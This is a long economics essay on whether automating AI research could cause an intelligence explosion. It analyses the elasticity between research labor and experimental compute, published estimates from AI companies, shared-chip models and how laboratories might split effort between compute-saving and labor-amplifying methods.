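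This answer is weaker if much of the measured progress came from older inventions whose savings grew with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Efficiency could then have kept improving steadily while researchers made fewer important discoveries. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that his team found that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. This also supports the skeptics, because a laboratory that replaced large experiments with many small ones might miss the most valuable methods.

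Davidson gives the most weight to two other considerations, the first being that the ceilings seem too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as running smaller experiments and optimizing every part of the software, he finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running an experiment at a hundredth of the size. With equal weights on compute and labor, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.3. If compute starts at two-thirds of costs, the same ceiling corresponds to about −0.18, so his intuition implies an even weaker bottleneck. He concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed. Nobody has observed a laboratory near these limits.

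A laboratory can also choose among several methods of improving AI, each with its own ρ, and will use whichever makes the best use of its labor. It might rely on small experiments or on better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. This argument requires at least one method that takes little compute and does not soon stop yielding improvements. Davidson suggests candidates but gives no evidence that such a method exists.

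He puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here means that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

Even with no ceiling, an explosion isn't certain. Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to research, which are above 1 if doubling research inputs more than doubles software efficiency. Using growth rates at OpenAI after 2022, they find returns of about 0.96 when labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows and σ is one, they multiply this by labor's share, about a third, and get 0.32. The same correction puts all their estimates for other areas of AI below 1. Davidson, by contrast, considers the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion when σ is one (ρ = 0).

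### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They assume that a laboratory produces its research at the lowest cost, so the last dollar it spends on researchers adds as much as the last dollar it spends on chips. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, the laboratory uses more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

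ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r).

K is research compute, H is the number of human researchers, w is the cost of employing one and r is the price of compute. H stands for all research labor, on the assumption that AI systems contributed almost none before 2025. If compute became half as expensive relative to staff, a laboratory with a σ of 0.5 would use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 2.58 would use six times as much.

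The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu fit the equation by regression to 27 company-year observations and give each company its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the result. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in these years, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. If the inputs had been complements, that share should have fallen.

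In their alternative model, the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs large enough to give reliable results about the laboratory's biggest models. The number of experiments is

E = x × K/T,

where T is the compute used for training those models and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run one-thousandth the size of the full one is informative enough, x is 1,000. Replacing compute with experiments in the production function changes the regression to

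ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T.

If σ were zero, compute per researcher would rise in proportion to the size of training runs, and prices would not matter. The estimate is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model does not allow a negative σ. Chip time became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, as they would if they had no good substitute for experiments.

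| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in parentheses are ordinary standard errors, which are probably too small because there are only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, adding random errors to the data based on their uncertainty about each figure. This raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 with raw compute and 0.42 with experiments. The 95 percent ranges are then about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and anything up to about 0.7 for experiments, so imprecise data alone do not explain why the two models disagree.

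The experiments model gives a σ near or below zero in every row, but the raw-compute model is less consistent. Its range includes values below one from 2020 onward, and its estimate is below one when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe that estimate as qualitatively similar to the others, but it would reverse the direction of research.

Many of the figures behind these estimates are guesses. The employee counts include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's. For the other years, they come mainly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

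The roughest assumption is that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The ratio may be wrong, since Epoch AI later estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. An error by the same factor throughout would be harmless because it would change only the constant. If the ratio changed over time, however, both estimates could be wrong.

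The assumption that K is always a third of T is particularly damaging to the experiments model. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at x/3 in every observation, so only the number of staff varies. It also makes K and T the same series apart from a factor of three, which partly explains why this regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation in compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

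They nevertheless lean toward it. If the raw-compute model were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. That is a good reason to doubt the raw-compute model, but it doesn't establish the alternative, because an additional variable can make an estimate worse when both models are wrong. They acknowledge that it is not obvious which model is right and that the data for the raw-compute model are better.

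### Why prices alone cannot identify σ

The regression equations leave out the multipliers A_L and A_K. Least-cost production actually requires

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ × (A_K/A_L)^(σ−1).

If A_K/A_L changes when the relative price w/r changes, a regression that includes only prices attributes both effects to σ. The theory of directed technical change predicts that A_K/A_L will change with w/r, because inventors respond to the same prices and quantities as the managers who buy chips and hire staff.

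The size of the error is easy to calculate in the simplest version of Acemoglu's model. Once inventors have fully adjusted, A_K/A_L is proportional to (K/L)^(σ−1). Substituting this into the equation puts K/L on both sides, with an exponent of (σ−1)² on the right. Since 1−(σ−1)² = σ(2−σ), solving for K/L gives

K/L = constant × (w/r)^(1/(2−σ))

for values of σ below 2. A regression on long-run data would therefore measure 1/(2−σ) instead of σ. It would report 0.67 if σ were 0.5, and 2 if σ were 1.5. A measured value of 2.58 would imply a σ of 1.61. The measured value is always on the same side of one as σ, so this kind of contamination changes the size of the estimate but not the direction it implies. A measured value near zero doesn't fit the model at all, because the lowest long-run value it allows is 0.5. The experiments estimate would have to describe companies that had not yet adjusted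 their technology.

Technology can also change for reasons unrelated to prices, which may put the estimate of σ on the wrong side of one. Growth in training runs could cause such a change. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the largest run, a chip-hour covers a smaller part of an experiment each year, so A_K effectively falls. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that labor's price relative to compute doubles every two years, and that training runs grow 4.2-fold a year. A cost-minimizing laboratory would then increase its compute per researcher about 2.4-fold a year. A regression on prices alone would give a σ of about 2.6, although the inputs are strong complements. The price trend is invented, but the example shows how the raw-compute result could arise even if the experiments model is closer to the truth.

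Whitfill and Wu also point out that researchers who learn to make better use of compute may both earn more and use more of it, which would look like substitution in response to prices. To reduce this problem, they use instrumental variables, keeping only the changes in relative prices that they can predict from local wages for skilled workers. The estimates become 2.77 with raw compute and 0.13 with experiments, so the disagreement remains.

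This technique cannot remove the effect of directed invention, because high wages give a laboratory the same reason to change what it invents whether they are due to its location or something else. In the experiments model, local wages are also a slightly weak predictor of relative prices, with a test statistic of 9.9, when economists usually want at least 10.

### What each estimate implies for the direction of research

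A tenfold rise in research labor multiplies the value of a one percent improvement in labor, relative to the same improvement in compute, by 10^ρ, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ. The table applies this formula to the values of σ in the dispute and to one from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's default is ρ = −0.65. That value describes how well different labor tasks can replace one another in the whole economy, so it is only a point of comparison for AI research.

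| Source of the value | σ | Relative value of labor-amplifying progress, equal costs at start | The same, if compute starts at two-thirds of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| *GATE*, labor tasks in the economy | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Davidson, ρ = −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
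| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute, different prices | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Davidson, ρ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute, 2020 onward | 1.49 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Values of σ below 1 favor compute-saving methods over labor-amplifying ones, assuming that both kinds are equally easy to find. Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about how strong the compute bottleneck is, but neither argues for a σ above 1, so neither view implies that an abundance of researchers tilts research toward labor-amplifying methods. In Davidson's range, the tilt toward compute-saving methods is slight at most. Only the raw-compute regressions clearly favor labor-amplifying methods.

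The initial cost shares also matter, as the last column shows. If compute already accounts for two-thirds of costs, compute-saving methods are twice as valuable as labor-saving ones before any AI researchers are added. At a σ of 1.49, the tenfold increase in labor would then only make the two about equally valuable.

The experiments estimate implies the strongest preference for saving compute, but only for a narrow class of methods. Under its assumptions, a better training algorithm does not let a laboratory run more near-frontier experiments, because the laboratory also uses the algorithm to build a more capable frontier model, and experiments must keep up with that model. The laboratory can run more experiments only by raising x, for example by learning to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, unless it keeps its largest model at the same level of capability for a while and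 uses better algorithms to test more ideas at that level. Davidson and Whitfill have discussed this last option for the case in which AI researchers also become cheaper to run.

### Doubts about a constant elasticity

All these calculations assume that σ stays the same however much the ratio of labor to compute changes. The company data come from years when compute per employee was mostly rising, whereas automation would make research labor abundant relative to compute. A σ estimated from those years might not apply once research is automated.

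The formula also implies things about the past that are hard to accept. With ρ = −0.4, equal cost shares today and unchanged multipliers, labor would have accounted for only 6 percent of costs in a laboratory with a thousandth of today's compute per researcher. Doubling the number of researchers there would have sped up research by less than 4 percent. Yet small groups with very little compute made important discoveries in the 2010s. A defender of the formula could say that experiments needed less compute then, so A_K was higher, but one could then infer little about the past from the production function without a separate record of A_K.

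In a thought experiment about the distant future, Davidson imagines an unlimited number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which would replace an experiment entirely with labor. This would be absurdly wasteful, but it means that a fixed ceiling cannot be right in the extreme case.

Counting researchers may also be the wrong way to measure AI labor. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be little use, and that it is unclear whether one researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones. Even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by Trammell that limits how quickly a sudden increase in research effort can improve software, but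 note that it is harder to estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows the form of the production function, because it depends on how much research benefits from greater intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people. They suggest measuring how much research output responds to each input under current conditions, which does not require knowing the whole function. These measurements would be enough to compare a small compute-saving improvement with a small labor-amplifying one today, but not to predict the effect of a tenfold rise in labor.

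Research published in 2026 has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive, mainly because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, but this is the elasticity between the tasks that make up AI research, which either people or AI systems perform. The paper mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor but leaves that role to future work.

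### Experiments that could measure σ

A laboratory could avoid the problem of technology responding to prices by varying the inputs itself. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary. Only an organization that can afford a frontier training run can check the result at frontier scale.

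If the laboratory randomizes only compute budgets, it can measure the value of more compute. To measure how well labor can replace compute, it would also have to vary labor. Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning teams random amounts of both, which they note would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. The experiment would have to be short to measure σ with technology held fixed. Over several months, a team with many agents and few chips would probably invent ways to use less compute, which would affect the estimate.

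The cheapest proposal is to survey managers on how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The estimate for doubling both provides a baseline, because extra work may overlap. If doubling everything produces only 1.6 times as much progress, a low estimate for doubling researchers alone does not necessarily mean that compute is the bottleneck.

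A doubling may be too small a change for such a survey to be informative. With equal cost shares and no overlap, the constant-elasticity function gives these results when only labor increases:

| σ | Research output with twice the labor | Research output with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

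A manager could perhaps tell the first row from the others, but hardly anyone could say whether doubling the number of researchers would bring 40 percent more progress or 47 percent. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the cases much better, though managers have less experience with increases that large. When the researchers are AI systems, it is practical to test a tenfold increase on a real project.

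The survey could also help determine the direction of research without an estimate of σ. Doubling an input's multiplier has the same effect as doubling the input, so the answers about twice the researchers and twice the compute also compare a labor-amplifying improvement with a compute-saving one of the same large size. If a laboratory repeated the survey as its AI workforce grew faster than its compute, a growing preference among managers for the extra compute would be evidence that σ is below one.

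## When researchers and experiments share the same chips

The estimates of σ from company data treat research labor and compute as separate supplies, since a laboratory can hire people without giving up chips. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a chip-hour that a model uses to design experiments can't be used to run them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match experts at AI research, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming the systems cost about as much to run as they do now. But a company that used all its chips this way would have none left for experiments.

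### How a laboratory would divide its chips

Suppose AI systems supply all the research labor. Let K_inf be the inference compute that runs them and K_exp the experimental compute. The laboratory can move chips from one use to the other, but the total is fixed. Research progress is

R = F(A_cog K_inf, A_exp K_exp),

where A_cog is the amount of research work a model does per chip-hour and A_exp is the number of useful experiments per chip-hour. Labor-amplifying methods raise A_cog and compute-saving methods raise A_exp. The calculations below are an illustration using the constant-elasticity production function, not a published result.

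The laboratory makes the most progress when one more chip-hour adds the same amount in either use. If the production function gives both inputs equal weight, this condition is

A_cog^ρ × K_inf^(ρ−1) = A_exp^ρ × K_exp^(ρ−1).

Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ, solving for the ratio of the two kinds of compute gives

K_inf/K_exp = (A_cog/A_exp)^(σ−1).

Unequal weights multiply the right side by [a/(1−a)]^σ, where a is the weight of research labor.

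A chip-hour costs the same whether it runs a researcher or an experiment. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is therefore also the ratio of the two cost shares:

s_L/s_K = K_inf/K_exp.

Under the cost-share rule, this ratio sets the direction of research. If a laboratory has divided its chips well and uses 30 percent of them to run AI researchers, a one percent rise in A_cog adds 0.3 percent to research output and a one percent rise in A_exp adds 0.7 percent. The laboratory could compare the two kinds of method from its chip records, without knowing σ. If it has divided its chips badly, the records reflect only its managers' beliefs about what each use is worth, as Cunningham and colleagues note about cost shares in general.

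### A tenfold rise in research work per chip-hour

Now suppose AI researchers and experiments each start with half the chips. A new model then does ten times as much research work per chip-hour as the old one, while experiments take as many chip-hours as before.

| σ | Price of research labor relative to experiments (1 at start) | Quantity of research labor relative to experiments (1 at start) | Share of chips running AI researchers | Research output, relative to start |
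|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 24% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 91% | 5.5 |

The relative price falls tenfold in every row, because a given amount of research work now takes a tenth of the chip time. The elasticity σ determines how much more research labor the laboratory uses in response. With separate supplies, the quantity of labor rose tenfold in every case and σ determined how far its price fell. The dividing line is at σ = 1 whether the supplies are shared or separate.

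When design work and experiments are complements, a laboratory shifts chips away from its AI researchers as they become more productive. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each experiment takes 50 chip-hours to design and 50 to run, and neither kind of work can replace the other, so σ is zero. If the AI researchers become ten times as productive, design takes only 5 chip-hours and the total falls from 100 to 55. The laboratory can then run 1.8 times as many experiments, with about 9 percent of its chips doing the design work. Halving the running time would now save 25 chip-hours per experiment, while halving the remaining design time would save only 2.5.

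When σ is below one, sharing chips weakens the preference for compute-saving methods. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of labor's cost share to compute's falls to 0.32, compared with 0.1 when the laboratory could not convert one input into the other. Moving chips from researchers to experiments relieves part of the shortage. At σ = 2, sharing makes the shift in cost shares larger. The ratio rises to 10 instead of 3.2 because the laboratory moves chips from experiments to the more productive researchers.

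To find how the laboratory should divide its research effort, suppose that each multiplier grows in proportion to the square root of the effort spent on it. Doubling the growth rate then takes four times the effort, which is Kennedy's quarter-circle frontier in another form. If e is the fraction of effort that goes to labor-amplifying methods, the laboratory chooses e to maximize

s_L √e + s_K √(1−e),

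and the best choice satisfies

e/(1−e) = (s_L/s_K)².

After the tenfold rise, labor-amplifying methods should receive about 9 percent of the effort at σ = 0.5, half at σ = 1 and 99 percent at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, A_exp then grows 3.2 times as fast as A_cog, which gradually brings the cost shares back toward equality. At σ = 2, A_cog grows ten times as fast as A_exp and the shares move further apart.

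The initial division of chips can matter as much as σ. If AI researchers had used only 10 percent of the chips at the start, a tenfold rise in A_cog would reduce their share to about 3 percent at σ = 0.5 and raise it to 53 percent at σ = 2. In the second case, the two kinds of method would be almost equally valuable. Buying more chips doesn't affect the direction of research in this model, because with ten times as many chips the laboratory would run ten times as many researchers and experiments.

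### While people still do some of the research

Human researchers make the chip records harder to interpret. Suppose people and AI systems do the same kind of work, σ is 0.5, and the laboratory initially spends equal amounts on staff and on experimental compute. It runs no AI researchers until A_cog reaches a threshold where a chip-hour of their work is worth as much as a chip-hour of experiments. When A_cog is twice that threshold, AI researchers should use about 12 percent of the chips. Their share peaks at 17 percent when A_cog is nearly six times the threshold, and falls to 8 percent when it is a hundred times the threshold.

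The share rises early on because AI systems are joining a workforce that used no chips for its own thinking. OpenAI has reported a large rise in the share of research compute that runs coding agents, but this could happen whether σ is above or below one. A better test would come after AI systems do most of the work. If their share of chips then falls as they become cheaper relative to experiments, σ is probably below one.

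### Raising the ceiling on research speed

Sharing chips raises the ceiling on research speed that applies when σ is below one. With unlimited A_cog, the laboratory could do all the useful thinking with almost no chips and give the rest to experiments. The ceiling is then

(1−a)^(1/ρ) × A_exp × K,

where K is the total number of chip-hours. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, the ceiling is four times the starting pace, compared with twice the starting pace if the laboratory could not move chips from researchers to experiments. In the same way, Davidson's 32-fold ceiling becomes 64-fold if researchers initially use half the chips.

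The formula contains A_exp but not A_cog. If a new method halves the chip time each experiment needs, A_exp doubles and so does the ceiling. AI researchers can therefore relieve the compute bottleneck by finding such methods, even with a fixed stock of chips. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether they find them quickly enough to make up for later ones being harder to find.

### Davidson and Whitfill on two kinds of efficiency

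Whitfill and Wu originally argued that, when σ is below one, more AI researchers could cause an explosion only under an extreme condition. In their model, A measures the quality of algorithms, and an exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. With constant research effort, doubling A multiplies the rate of further improvement by 2^φ. When experimental compute limits research effort, an explosion would require φ to be above one. But if φ were above one, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu considered implausible.

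Davidson replied that more efficient software gives a laboratory both more experiments and more AI researchers from the same chips. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Another participant in the discussion expected experiments to become cheaper more slowly than AI labor. Davidson agreed that the rates could differ and proposed a separate equation for each kind of efficiency. With an exponent λ that Whitfill added to allow for duplicated work, the equations are

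dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp K_exp, A_cog K_inf)^λ

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp K_exp, A_cog K_inf)^λ.

If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 50 percent.

Whitfill worked out when these equations produce an explosion, which here means that AI researchers' efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time. One kind of efficiency can sustain an explosion through its own effect on research only if its φ plus λ is above one, so that doubling that efficiency, and research effort with it, more than doubles the efficiency's rate of improvement.

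When σ is below one, the slower-growing kind of efficiency limits research effort, so both kinds must meet the condition. (The exception is a φ_cog above one, which would cause an explosion even with human researchers alone.) When σ is above one, the faster-growing kind can drive research by itself, so only one kind has to meet the condition.

| φ_cog | φ_exp | λ | Result if σ is below one | Result if σ is above one |
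|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | explosion | explosion |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no explosion | explosion |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no explosion | no explosion |

These exponents are invented, but they show when σ matters. If research on both kinds of efficiency has high enough returns, an explosion follows whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes. If research on only one kind does, the outcome depends on σ. Whitfill had thought σ was crucial and said the exchange changed his mind.

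In these equations, the laboratory cannot choose a direction, because the same research effort improves both kinds of efficiency and the division of chips is fixed. Splitting the effort in constant proportions would slow both kinds of progress without changing the exponents. In the middle row with σ below one, a laboratory could speed up progress by putting nearly all its effort into compute-saving methods, but it could not make that progress explosive.

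Davidson's point also affects the company data, because better algorithms made each chip-hour more useful over time. When Whitfill tried correcting for this by assuming that efficiency doubled every eight months, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. But he counted the improvement only as a lower price of compute. A cost-minimizing laboratory would also have more effective compute, and counting both changes should bring an estimate that starts above one closer to one, but not below it.

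### When savings on experiments cancel out

Davidson's argument may not hold if experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Suppose a lab has enough experimental compute for ten frontier-size runs a year, and a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. If the lab uses the gain to build a more capable model, each experiment needs as much compute as before, and the lab can still run only ten a year.

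Whitfill expressed this as

experiments = (A × K_exp)/(A × K_train),

where K_train is the compute for the frontier training run. The algorithmic gain appears above and below the line and cancels. AI researchers may become cheaper, but the number of experiments does not change, and with strong complements the bottleneck remains.

If the laboratory instead keeps building models at the old capability level for a while, it can run twenty experiments. This may hurt a company whose competitors keep releasing better models, but a laboratory that mainly wanted to speed up research might accept the delay.

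Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experimental compute must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, partly because more research might improve predictions from very small runs.

### Tadepalli's model of capability and efficiency

The models so far assume that enough copies of a less capable AI system can replace a better one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He writes that, taken literally, it would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

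His model divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two ways AI improves. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. People do the remaining tasks, and the tasks are complements.

If L is the research labor of the human staff, X is the labor that AI systems can supply and α is the share of tasks they can do, research output cannot exceed either of these limits:

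L + X

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor makes research at most 5.9 times as fast as the staff could make it alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. But if the available chips supply only as much labor as the staff, research can go at most twice as fast as it did originally, however many tasks AI can do.

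Efficiency gains alone are therefore limited by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same AI labor over more tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains the same mechanism for an entire economy. When machines take over half the tasks that people still do, people can put twice as much labor into each remaining task, but each machine-performed task gets less machinery. This automation acts like an invention that makes human labor more productive and machines less productive.

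Tadepalli estimates the returns to research for each margin. For an explosion, both returns must be above one. He calculates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research labor:

0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Both numbers are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold. So each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

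For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling due to human-only tasks about 11-fold.

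The central estimates satisfy both conditions, but the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency was the weaker margin in 80 percent. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the distributions only represent the range of published evidence.

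The efficiency estimate combines sources that disagree greatly. Half its weight comes from the falling cost of getting a fixed test score from publicly released models, and half from three measures of training efficiency. The returns would rise to 1.36 if the estimate used only the cost data, and fall to 0.10 if it used only the part of training progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

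The model leaves out experimental compute, but the top of Tadepalli's range for the growth of research inputs, 1.15, includes experimental compute as well as staff. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives efficiency returns of 0.80, too low for an explosion. Some of the past progress that his central estimate attributes to researchers may have come from their growing supply of experiments.

Both margins concern the supply of research labor. The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck might lead a laboratory to work on cheaper AI researchers rather than ones that can do more kinds of task. But the laboratory can't tell from this finding whether to work on compute-saving methods instead. If experiments complement research labor, Whitfill's reasoning suggests that an explosion also requires experiments to become cheaper quickly enough, which would be a third condition.

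### Methods that improve researchers and experiments together

Many algorithms make models cheaper both to train and to run. In the shared-chip model, the value of a method is

s_L × (percentage gain in A_cog) + s_K × (percentage gain in A_exp).

A method that raises both multipliers by one percent raises research output by one percent at any σ. After the tenfold rise, if σ = 0.5, a method that helps only experiments must raise A_exp by 1.3 percent to increase output as much, and one that helps only AI researchers must raise A_cog by 4.2 percent. If σ = 2, the required gains are 11 percent for experiments and 1.1 percent for AI researchers. A laboratory unsure about σ therefore has reason to look for methods that help both.

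How often one method helps both researchers and experiments depends on what the experiments involve. Testing a new architecture mostly requires training, whereas automated researchers use inference. But some experiments use a lot of inference too, for example when models generate data or make many attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. If such experiments become more common, more efficient inference will raise A_exp as well as A_cog. In the limit, the two multipliers rise in proportion, so σ no longer affects the direction of research.

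A laboratory can also raise A_cog without inventing anything, by training a small model for longer until it matches a larger one that takes more compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The laboratory does the extra training once and saves compute on every run, so the training is worthwhile only if it runs the model often enough. The market-size effect works the same way, because a larger AI workforce makes the investment more worthwhile.

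Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and inference efficiency as two lines of research that help each other. More efficient training produces more capable models, which can find better inference methods. More efficient inference then supports more AI researchers, who can work on training. This loop can make progress self-sustaining even when gains in training efficiency alone could not.

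They consider it weak at present, based on a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labor costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of additional speed on the same task. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run. Their spending included experimental compute as well as inference, so a shortage of experiments cannot easily explain the result. The result fits Tadepalli's view that more copies of a model do not make up for what it cannot do.

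Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most with improvements that researchers can test with little compute, such as those to inference, rather than with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. This could favor labor-amplifying methods even when the cost shares do not. In the tenfold case at σ = 0.5, the two kinds of method would receive equal effort if a given amount of effort raised A_cog 3.2 times as fast as A_exp. But an easy line of work may soon reach its limit. For example, if software already runs a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, research can at most double the software's speed.

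The laboratory also uses chips outside research. More efficient inference lowers the cost of serving customers, and more efficient training improves the next product. K_inf/K_exp does not include these benefits, so a company with many customers may work on making inference more efficient even when more efficient experiments would help more with research alone.

### A laboratory that plans ahead

Current cost shares can mislead a laboratory because methods remain useful for years. Suppose AI researchers and experiments each use half the chips, σ is 0.5, and the laboratory expects a model arriving in one year to do ten times as much research work per chip-hour. Suppose also that a method discovered today will be useful for three years. A compute-saving method is then worth 2.5 times as much as a labor-amplifying method with the same percentage gain, without discounting and counting the faster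 research after the new model arrives. The laboratory should spend about 14 percent of its effort on labor-amplifying methods, rather than the 50 percent it would choose based on today's shares.

Trammell and Korinek study the same problem for a whole economy, applying Acemoglu's result to one in which machines accumulate but the number of workers does not. If AI turned machines from complements into good enough substitutes for workers, improving only the machines would typically become efficient, provided both kinds of invention cost the same. The right choice depends on which input will be plentiful later. An AI laboratory can use the same chips to run AI researchers or experiments, so it needs to forecast the ratio A_cog/A_exp instead of two separate supplies.

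When σ is above one, following current shares can commit a laboratory to the wrong line of research. With σ = 2 and the exponents from the middle row of the table, only research on AI researchers' efficiency can sustain an explosion. But if A_exp starts at ten times A_cog, the square-root rule puts only 1 percent of effort into labor-amplifying methods. Each compute-saving invention then makes experiments look even more attractive. A laboratory that aims to accelerate research and plans far enough ahead might accept slower progress at first to improve AI researchers. Whether it should depends on φ_cog and φ_exp, and nobody has measured either with much confidence.

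### What the formal models leave out

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed directed technical change as future work. Their model has separate equations for training and inference efficiency, but no rule for how a laboratory divides its effort between the two kinds of efficiency.

Tadepalli's paper followed in October. In his model, a single level of technology determines both capability and efficiency, so a laboratory cannot improve one by sacrificing the other. He leaves how a developer would divide its compute among inference, experiments and training to later work.

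In a fuller model, a laboratory would choose how to divide its chips and its research effort at the same time, because the search for new methods uses the same chips. The result would depend on how much agent time and experimental compute each kind of research takes, which the laboratory could estimate by recording both for each project.

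## What AI researchers were put to work on, 2025 to 2026

No laboratory has published a record of how much agent time and compute it uses for each kind of research. But Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have described jobs they gave to AI systems, usually with a figure for the gain, and METR has tested agents on a public training problem. The jobs aimed at making trained models cheaper to run count as labor-amplifying, because automated researchers are themselves trained models.

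### Schedules and kernels at Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better versions of a program by trial and error. Google's Gemini models propose changes, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. The system works only on problems for which someone has written such a test.

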